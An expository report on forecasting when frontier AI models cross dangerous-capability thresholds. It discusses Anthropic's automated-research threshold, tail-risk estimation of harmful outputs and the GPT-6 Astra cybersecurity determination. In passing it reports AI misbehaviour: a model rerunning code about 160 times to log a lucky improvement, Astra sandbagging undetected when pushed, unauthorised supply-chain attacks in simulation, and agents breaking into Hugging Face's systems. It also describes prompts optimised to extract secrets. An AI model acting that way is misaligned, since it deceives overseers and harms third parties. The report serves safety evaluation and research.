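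### A threshold defined by acceleration

The slope ratio mattered because Anthropic defines its capability threshold for automated AI research partly by the pace of progress. Its models cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI automation of the research dramatically accelerates progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Two of the three ratios for Mythos Preview were at or above 2, but Anthropic judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that it had not crossed the threshold.

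The most important factor was staff's experience from extensive daily use. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one case it reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement that it could record as an improvement. Of 18 people Anthropic surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic relied heavily on judgements like these because the models had passed nearly all the automated tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that the company's earlier conclusion about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

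Anthropic gave four reasons to think that AI did not cause the acceleration itself. It traced the gains it could identify to human research, and the people involved said in interviews that AI had given them no significant help. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because the company shared the details only with selected reviewers.

Anthropic also argued that the timing was wrong. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so an acceleration up to its release would be evidence that those models had sped up research, not that Mythos Preview had. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this supports the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should speed it up more. The objection is sound, but it applies only if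 AI did help.

The third reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gets a very different answer. It assumes that two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. If staff work L times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of

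(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

By this formula, a fourfold speed-up of all staff work makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a 5.3-fold speed-up is enough to double it. The fortyfold uplift that Anthropic's estimate implies would make progress more than five times as fast. The result depends heavily on the exponent, for which Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold speed-up makes progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, so the same survey answer could put the company well below its threshold or just above it. Redwood Research also doubts the fourfold figure and guesses that the real speed-up was about 1.55, which would make progress 1.2 times as fast, so the dispute is partly about what staff meant when they answered the survey.

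Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. The company acknowledged a selection bias, since it had focused on claims of success and might have missed contributions that nobody reported.

The later models supported Anthropic's judgement more than any of these arguments did, because a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should have kept bending the curve upwards. But forecasting this threshold is circular in a way that forecasting the hacking and biology thresholds is not. For those, a forecaster assumes a rate of progress and works out when capability will reach a given level. Here the crossing is itself a change in the rate, so a forecaster who assumes either a constant rate or a doubling has already assumed whether the crossing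 will happen. To avoid this, the forecaster needs evidence about causes, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers and how much that speeds up progress.

A crossing is hard to recognise from the trend for a similar reason. An acceleration appears in the index only after developers have finished the models it helped them build, and by then the AI that caused it has been in use for months. In September Anthropic acknowledged that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration.

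The index could rise in a straight line even if AI were doing a growing share of the research, if improvements are also getting harder to find. Anthropic described its use of recent models as a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. The index doesn't measure how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Zinner reported that Anthropic's November determination that it had met the threshold relied on expectations about future models.

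This threshold also affects forecasts for all the others. If AI-driven research doubled the rate of progress, models would reach the thresholds for hacking and biology sooner. Forecasters should therefore not treat the crossings of different thresholds as independent.

### The case for a plateau

Progress could also slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Growth on an S-curve is fastest at the midpoint and then slows as the curve approaches a ceiling. They found that the curve passed its midpoint in June 2025.

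They also proposed an explanation in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Multiplying S-curves can produce long stretches of nearly exponential growth. If one technology improves horizons tenfold over two years and another does the same over the next two, horizons grow a hundredfold in what looks like a single exponential trend. Once both have levelled off, growth stops unless a third technology arrives. In their fit, the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve was due to pass its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

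The single S-curve fitted past data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives the few longest horizons most of the influence, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested it on the same models they used to fit it. They claim only that a plateau is a plausible alternative.

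Later models don't fit the single S-curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated midpoint, so the ceiling is less than twice the curve's value at GPT-5's release. Given the small average error, that value is within about 20 minutes of GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which puts the ceiling below 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours. METR's revision of its test may explain part of the difference, but probably not a factor of more than two.

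The two-part version allows more growth. In June 2026 both of its curves were at or past their midpoints, so each could at most double again, and the horizon could grow by less than a factor of four. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a fourfold increase is about 11 points on the public index. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is 3.5 points above June's record of 162.5, or about a third of that increase. Anthropic's models also kept improving over the summer at roughly their old rate.

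Even if the predicted dates proved clearly wrong, this would not refute the underlying argument. Ge and colleagues predict a plateau only if no breakthrough as important as reasoning arrives, so a defender could attribute any further growth to a new breakthrough. METR's exponential, as they interpret it, depends on such breakthroughs continuing. The disagreement is therefore about how often new techniques appear, which no curve fitted to past horizons can settle. Reasoning arrived as progress in base models was slowing, which favours continued growth. AI that helps with research might also make breakthroughs more frequent. But developers may be unable to keep increasing their spending on computing power at the present pace.

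### Forecasting with several possible rates

A forecaster who suspects a break can give recent models more weight, but this makes the estimate noisier. With 12 quarterly jumps and the running example's spread of 3 points, if the rate has been constant, averaging all 12 gives the yearly rate with a typical error of 3.5 points, while averaging only the last four gives an error of 6. If the rate doubled from 15.5 to 31 a year ago, the estimate from all 12 is too low by 10 points, which raises its typical error to 11, while the error from the last four stays at 6. Using only the last four has the lower average squared error if the probability of such a break is above about 22%. A compromise is to reduce each jump's weight gradually with age, which doesn't require a specific break date.

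A forecaster can average over models instead of choosing between one line and two, weighting each model's prediction by the probability that the model is right. The Bayesian information criterion is a standard way to approximate how strongly the data support each model. It rewards a closer fit and penalises extra parameters. In the earlier example with 12 models, two lines halved the sum of squares but used three more parameters than one line, counting the break date. The criterion favours two lines by a factor of 2⁶/12^1.5, or about 1.5, so a forecaster who began with a 20% probability of a break should raise it to 28%. The approximation is rough with so few data points, but it shows why a result that narrowly fails a significance test should still affect the forecast.

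In the running example, suppose there is a 70% probability that the rate is still 15.5 points a year and a 30% probability that it has risen to 28.8, the rate from the break at Opus 4.5. At the faster rate, the expected jump is 7.2 points, more than the 6-point gap, and the next model has a 66% chance of crossing the threshold, compared with 24% at the slower rate. The overall chance is 0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 66%, or 36%.

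Using the average rate of 19.5 points a year would have given 35%, so averaging introduces little error here. The error is proportionally larger for a distant threshold, where nearly all the risk comes from the fast rate. With a gap of 15 points, the mixture gives a 0.15% chance that the next model crosses, four times the figure from the average rate.

A possible plateau, by contrast, affects the forecast for the next model less than forecasts for later ones. If the forecaster moves 10 percentage points of probability from the rate of 15.5 points a year to a slow rate of 5, the next model's chance of crossing falls only from 36% to 35%, but the chance that the latest model is still below the threshold after a year rises from 4% to 9%. The possibility of a plateau therefore matters little to a developer deciding whether to prepare safeguards for its next model, but it does matter to one planning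 several years ahead.

Each new model then changes the probabilities. A jump of 2 points would cut the probability of the fast rate from 30% to 10%. A jump of 7 points would raise it only to 42%, because jumps that large are fairly common at the ordinary rate too. If the fast rate were correct, reaching 90% confidence in it would typically take about five generations, or more than a year. Pooling models from several developers would shorten this time if they all accelerated together.

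The rate could also change again during that time. A 5% chance of a change in each generation gives a 19% chance of at least one within a year. A forecaster should therefore never assign zero probability to any plausible rate, however steady recent progress has been.

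## Rare successes within a single model

The calculations so far concern the next model, but an existing model can also do something dangerous for the first time, because its answers vary between attempts and people keep sending it new requests. If the dangerous behaviour occurs once in a million attempts, a test of a thousand attempts has a 0.1% chance of catching it, while ten million attempts after release should produce about ten cases. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

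More data is available for applying extreme value statistics to rare successes within a single model than to jumps between models, because a developer can send one model thousands of queries, while Epoch AI's record contains only 12 jumps.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast dangerous answers from a test that produces none. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was dangerous, so a query that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts usually looks the same as a harmless one. They instead estimate the probability p that the model's answer to a given query shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

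score = −ln(−ln p)

The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, 0 for 37% and 2.25 for 90%. The score has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores never gives a probability above 100%.

Let S be the share of queries that score above a given level. Jones and colleagues assume that among the riskiest queries, ln S falls in a straight line as the score rises:

ln S = a × score + b

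This is how the tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which is their forecast for the riskiest of n queries:

score = −(ln n + b)/a

In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries gives a fitted line with a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. On this line, one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Extending the line gives the rest of the table.

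| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Probability of a dangerous answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.41, which divides −ln p by 1.5. This slope is uncertain because it is fitted to only ten scores. If the true increase is up to a third smaller or larger than the fitted one, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a probability between about 0.5% and 4%.

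If the model answers each query once, the line also implies that about one answer in 750,000 is dangerous, averaged over all queries. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is therefore 0.13% in 1,000 queries, 12% in 100,000 and 74% in a million. Half of this risk comes from queries rarer than one in 22,000, and a test of 1,000 queries would probably contain none of them.

### Forecast errors

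To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological hazards. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured risk by the probability of one particular short answer, which they could calculate exactly without sampling.

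The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer using this method can expect occasional enormous errors. Errors were smaller in larger tests, averaging 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

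The method did much better in a smaller but more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained the key information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three when assuming that the riskiest test query would remain the riskiest. These forecasts extrapolated less far, to at most 10,000 queries.

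These experiments mostly measure how often a safeguard fails, because the models already had the information and usually refused to give it. A capability threshold concerns skill, and none of the research described here applied the method to a dangerous skill such as hacking. The same mathematics should work for a skill if the chance of success varies smoothly between tasks, but success at hacking may not follow the same straight line as failures to refuse.

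### Many attempts at the same query

A user can send the same query many times. If the attempts are independent, a query with a one-in-10,000 chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on five open-weight models with 313 harmful requests, none of them disguised to get around safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, so two models with the same score on an ordinary test can carry different risks when people try repeatedly.

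Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute. To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, achieved similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack.

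With a probability for each query, they could estimate the risk for new ones. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

This is the same calculation as the chance of at least one flood in n years. To test the formula, Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which made 7,725 queries. They used a random 30% to estimate F, and the formula's results closely matched the other 70%.

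This was a fairly easy test, because a random split almost certainly puts some rewordings of every request in both parts. The method also takes F directly from the test results without fitting a tail, so it can't forecast a risk higher than any in the test. If one of about 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries will, but it gives zero if no test query does. Jones and colleagues' line avoids that jump but assumes a shape for the tail.

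### Why the line can fail

Extending the line assumes that the tail stays straight far beyond the test and that the test contains the kinds of query that cause the worst results after release. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, distinguished errors caused by these two assumptions from the noise of fitting a line to a few scores.

In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret while prompts tried to extract it. Prompts optimised by computer to break the model made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast is much too low, because a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one optimised prompt.

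The same kind of error occurred with natural prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts based on tests of 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend by model size.

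A forecaster can't fix this by raising every forecast. With tests of 5,000 prompts and deployments of 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five measures that Schwarzer and Niekum tried on real conversations. One of these was the probability of an offensive first word. When deployments were ten times the size of the test, forecasts of that probability were too low on average for tests of 1,000 prompts and too high for tests of 25,000. The line tends to overshoot when a measure is close to a ceiling that the test didn't reach.

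They propose training the model so that its riskiest scores do fall on a line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On toxic prompts, an earlier attempt left models unable to give usable replies, but a gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

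### Crossing a threshold without a new model

A model can cross a capability threshold in practice long after its release if people make more attempts. In the invented example, users send 100,000 relevant queries a month. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one dangerous answer within six months is 55%. If the number of queries doubles every three months, the chance is 78%. The model and the danger of each query are the same in both cases, but the monthly probability rises in the second because users send more queries.

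Cheaper computing has a similar effect. If the price of a query falls by 90%, an attacker with a fixed budget can try 100,000 queries instead of 10,000, which raises the best query's chance of success from 0.2% to 1.7%. An attacker who knew which query was best could repeat it 60 times and have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attacker can also choose between many cheap queries and fewer good ones. Jones and colleagues compared two models for writing these queries on a fixed budget, one 10 to 100 times as expensive as the other. Using their forecasts, they picked the better model in 63% of 223 cases, and in 79% of the cases where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

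More attempts help more with some thresholds than others. In hacking, a failed attempt often has little consequence, and success is obvious because the attacker's code either runs on the target or doesn't. An amateur with a million answers about biology has no easy way to tell which one is right, and checking even a few in a laboratory takes skill and money. Attempts are also not fully independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, and if its true chance of success on some of these is zero, more attempts won't help with them.

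A threshold defined by what a model "can" do therefore needs to include the number of attempts as well as the token budget. A developer could base that number on expected use and recalculate the risk as use grows, even without plans for a new model.

### When the queries change

All these forecasts again assume stationarity, here meaning that people will keep sending the same mixture of queries. Attackers try to change that mixture. In the invented example, suppose someone finds the riskiest of 100,000 queries and posts it online, and it grows to one query in a thousand. The average risk per answer rises more than thirteenfold, although the model is the same. The developer may then block that query, which changes the mixture again.

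Angell and colleagues found that small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised that probability from about one in a million to 19%.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the mildest type of password prompt and forecast for the other types, which raised the typical error from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 3.7. They also proved that if the deployment is large enough, two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have worst cases that differ by any amount. A developer who checks that this month's queries look like last month's therefore learns little about the rarest ones.

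The probability of a rare event is defined only for a specified set of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts from random numbers and estimated how often they caused extremely long answers. Their method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of answers exceed one length, 10% of those exceed a second, and 10% of those exceed a third, then one in 1,000 answers exceeds the third. The method took as few as 200 queries and worked on closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the estimates changed substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues do not offer them as forecasts of behaviour in real use.

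Real traffic gives a better starting point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways after release. For GPT-5.4, the worst prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the change in conversations would have thrown the prediction off by a factor of no more than about 2.5.

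That is encouraging for ordinary misbehaviour over a few months. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead raised the average error across three releases from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so even old queries were somewhat useful. But these behaviours were common enough to count directly, and the products changed little between releases. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains new tools or abilities, because people then start sending requests that no earlier model could handle.

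Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release by tracking the highest probability among incoming queries and updating the forecast as it rises. This adapts to gradual change, but it detects a new kind of attack only after someone has used it, which may be too late if a single success could be catastrophic.

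## Recognising a crossing when it happens

A developer learns that its model has crossed a capability threshold by testing the model and then deciding what the results mean. Both steps take time and either can go wrong, so the announcement may come weeks or months after the model gained the ability. Twenty-five days passed between OpenAI's first public warning about GPT-6 Astra and its conclusion that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Forecasters who treat the announcement date as the crossing date can make errors both in fitting their estimates and in settling their predictions.

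### A date between two tests

If a test in March shows that a model is below a threshold and a test in June shows that it is above, the crossing happened between the two tests. Statisticians call such a date interval-censored. Recording June as the crossing date makes the crossing look later than it was. If tests are three months apart and a crossing is equally likely at any time between them, the average error is six weeks.

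A constant delay in detecting crossings has little effect on estimates of the pace of progress, because it shifts every recorded date by about the same amount. A change in the testing schedule distorts these estimates more. Suppose models cross two thresholds 12 months apart, and the developer tests every six months around the first crossing but every month around the second. The average delay shrinks from three months to half a month, so the recorded dates are only 9.5 months apart on average, and progress looks 26% faster than it was.

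To avoid this, a forecaster can calculate the chance of a crossing anywhere in the interval under each possible rate of progress. If F(t) is the chance of a crossing by time t at a given rate, the chance of one between tests at times L and R is F(R) − F(L). In the continuous version of the running example, the gap is 6 points and the rate is equally likely to be 8 or 23 points a year. Suppose a test at three months shows no crossing yet, and one at six months shows that it has happened. The chance of this result was 30% at the slow rate and 38% at the fast rate, so the probability of the fast rate should rise from 50% to 55%. A forecaster who treated six months as the exact crossing date would lower it to 33%, because at the fast rate the crossing would usually have come sooner.

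The interval can be long when developers test mainly before release. OpenAI's framework requires tests before deployment, but it covers checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) only if the company's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A forecast that is too low can therefore delay the test that would have corrected it.

### Tests that misplace a model

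More frequent tests help only if their results are accurate. Weak elicitation is a common reason for underestimating a model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7% on its reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, with its own harness (scaffolding) and at 99.9% with OpenAI's. If a developer had treated a score of 80% as the sign of a crossing, its choice of harness would have determined whether it recorded one.

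Further training between a test and a release can also change whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed the harder of AISI's two cyber ranges, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that new versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier models can do. A test with few attempts can also miss a capability by chance, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time fails twice in a row about half the time.

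Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal in a test can look like inability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, for which OpenAI had chosen a score of 80% as a sign of a possible crossing. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound, which reduces the risk of missing a crossing but makes false alarms more likely.

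OpenAI retired the two automated tests it had used to recognise High capability in cybersecurity because recent models had saturated them. Saturated tests can still confirm that a model is past the High threshold, but they cannot show how close it is to the higher Critical threshold.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. When OpenAI pushed Astra to do this, the model could underperform without the company's monitors detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra held back in its capability tests. But if a model did so unprompted, its low scores would wrongly suggest that it was below the threshold. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assuming a conservative upper bound.

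The last step is a judgement. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and any other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, which adds delay. The company's leadership can reject its recommendations. Even the indicative thresholds depend on opinion. For three new tests of Critical capability in biology, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and still described the right level as difficult to set. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has required even more judgement.

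### When capability outruns the tests

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) calculates how likely evaluators are to notice a crossing and how late they will notice it. It places danger on a single scale. The inputs are the threshold, the model's true level of danger, the speed at which that level rises, and a detection rate r for each point on the scale, which is higher where evaluators have more good tests. The paper assumes that tests never detect danger above the model's true level. Evaluators use the highest level that any test detects as their estimate, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

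If y* is the threshold and y the model's true level, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

For a constant rate k, this simplifies to 1 − e^(−k(y − y*)). This formula has the same form as the chance of at least one flood in a period, with the distance above the threshold in place of time. The chance is close to zero just above the threshold, because few tests lie between the threshold and the model's true level.

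Bova and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and compared good tests with weak ones with a quarter of the detection rate. They then let the detection rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. Detection rates of 2 for the good tests and 0.5 for the weak ones reproduce their published results and give the following chances of detection.

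| Distance above threshold | Good tests throughout | Weak tests throughout | Good tests, few above 6 | Weak tests, few above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 86% | 39% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 78% | 89% | 50% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 92% | 91% | 59% |

When danger rises by one unit per step, the average lag is 0.5 steps with good tests throughout and 1.5 steps with weak tests. If a step is three months, these lags are about six weeks and four and a half months.

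When the weak tests run out, the chance of missing the crossing rises from just under 10% to about 40%. Yet the average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because it includes only detected crossings, and many that better tests would have detected late are now missed. A developer that judged its tests only by how quickly they had detected past crossings could therefore think the tests were improving when they were getting worse.

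The position of the good tests matters as much as their number. If the threshold lies above the point where tests become scarce, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%, however good the tests are below that point. Concentrating tests well above the threshold also works badly, because evaluators get little warning as the model approaches it. The average lag also grows by about one step, because few tests cover the range just past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulated developers that invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under competitive pressure. Early estimates of danger were accurate, which could give false confidence just before the tests ran out.

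These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured r for real tests. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, and found it hard to infer detection rates from either. The formula also treats success on different tests as independent. If a model refuses every dangerous request, or evaluators use the same poor scaffolding throughout, all the tests may fail together, and adding more will help less than the formula implies. False alarms also occur in practice, for instance when a model has seen the answers in training. The formula is most useful for showing that even excellent tests around the threshold can miss a model that crosses it if few of those tests are above the threshold.

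### GPT-6 Astra

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, met this threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the past few days and expert opinion. OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

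Other pauses overlapped with this one. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then letting them resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which halted some of Astra's training. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads remained paused.

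The large run restarted on 28 August under new security rules, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. Other smaller-scale work had continued throughout, so OpenAI slowed Astra's development without stopping it. Because the company was responding to both the break-in and the test results, an outsider could not have dated the crossing from the pauses alone.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI distrusted this result. In one task, for example, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

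The replacement set contained 20 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra produced working attacks on them much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far less output. During the test, it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. These two discoveries were direct evidence of the ability in the first part of the definition, whereas the set tested only the exploitation of known flaws.

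The expert-led assessments matched the definition most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas or steering its work. The targets were a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened against attack. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the specialists found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, which worked on the official version after another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the details.

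A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to judge how far these results would generalise. The date of the crossing is also uncertain. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which is below Critical, so its first crossing into Critical came after that model and no later than 1 September. Astra probably had the ability by 7 August, given the results that prompted the warning, but training during August may have contributed to the later results.

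On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold and that it judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The company may have become sure of the crossing earlier and waited until the safeguards were ready before publishing both conclusions. If so, the 25 days partly measure how long the safeguards took.

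### Outside checks

OpenAI chose most of the tests, ran the most important ones itself and decided what the results meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called the practice of slowing down for such risks fragile and said that "the referee is absent", because the US government was still working out rules for reviewing models before release. OpenAI informed the administration of its plans voluntarily, according to a White House official cited in Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and another company in the same position might not have done so.

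The main outside test of Astra's hacking ability only partly supports OpenAI's conclusion. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found new flaws in widely used products. However, Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any challenge in the hardest group. For one browser attack, Irregular switched off a protection that ordinary users have, so the attack would not have been enough by itself against them.

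Both parts of OpenAI's definition require hardened targets, so Irregular's results alone would not have shown whether Astra met it. Those results do not contradict OpenAI's findings, because a model can fail against one set of hardened systems and succeed against another. OpenAI also let Astra use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task) for more than a day, and that much computing could make a large difference to the results. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests that settled the question while OpenAI withholds the names of the targets.

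In this case the developer reached a more alarming conclusion than the outside evidence required, which is some reassurance that it was honest. It is weaker reassurance about self-assessment in general, because the public mostly hears about the crossings that developers choose to announce. Outside tests can also come too late to affect a release. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's launch, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That finding is more about the model's behaviour than its capabilities, but both affect the safeguards it needs.

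### Safeguards without proof of a crossing

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. The safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, and filters to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and adopted it as a precaution.

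Anthropic's policy at the time applied the stronger standard both to a model that had reached the threshold and to one that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Failure to rule out a crossing could therefore be enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic had raised this possibility when it launched Sonnet 3.7, which gave it time to prepare, and it said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

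A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the EA Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The safeguards may be the same, but the difference matters a great deal to a forecaster, because only a model that has reached ASL-3 is evidence about where the threshold lies. Anyone who counts Opus 4 as a confirmed crossing may place the threshold too low and forecast later crossings too early.

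Both companies acted on a suspicion, but Anthropic released its model without resolving it, while OpenAI resolved it before release. OpenAI's framework similarly requires extra safeguards during development both for models that have reached Critical and for those the company forecasts will reach it, so a forecast can create obligations before any test confirms it.

### Forecasting the warning and the finding

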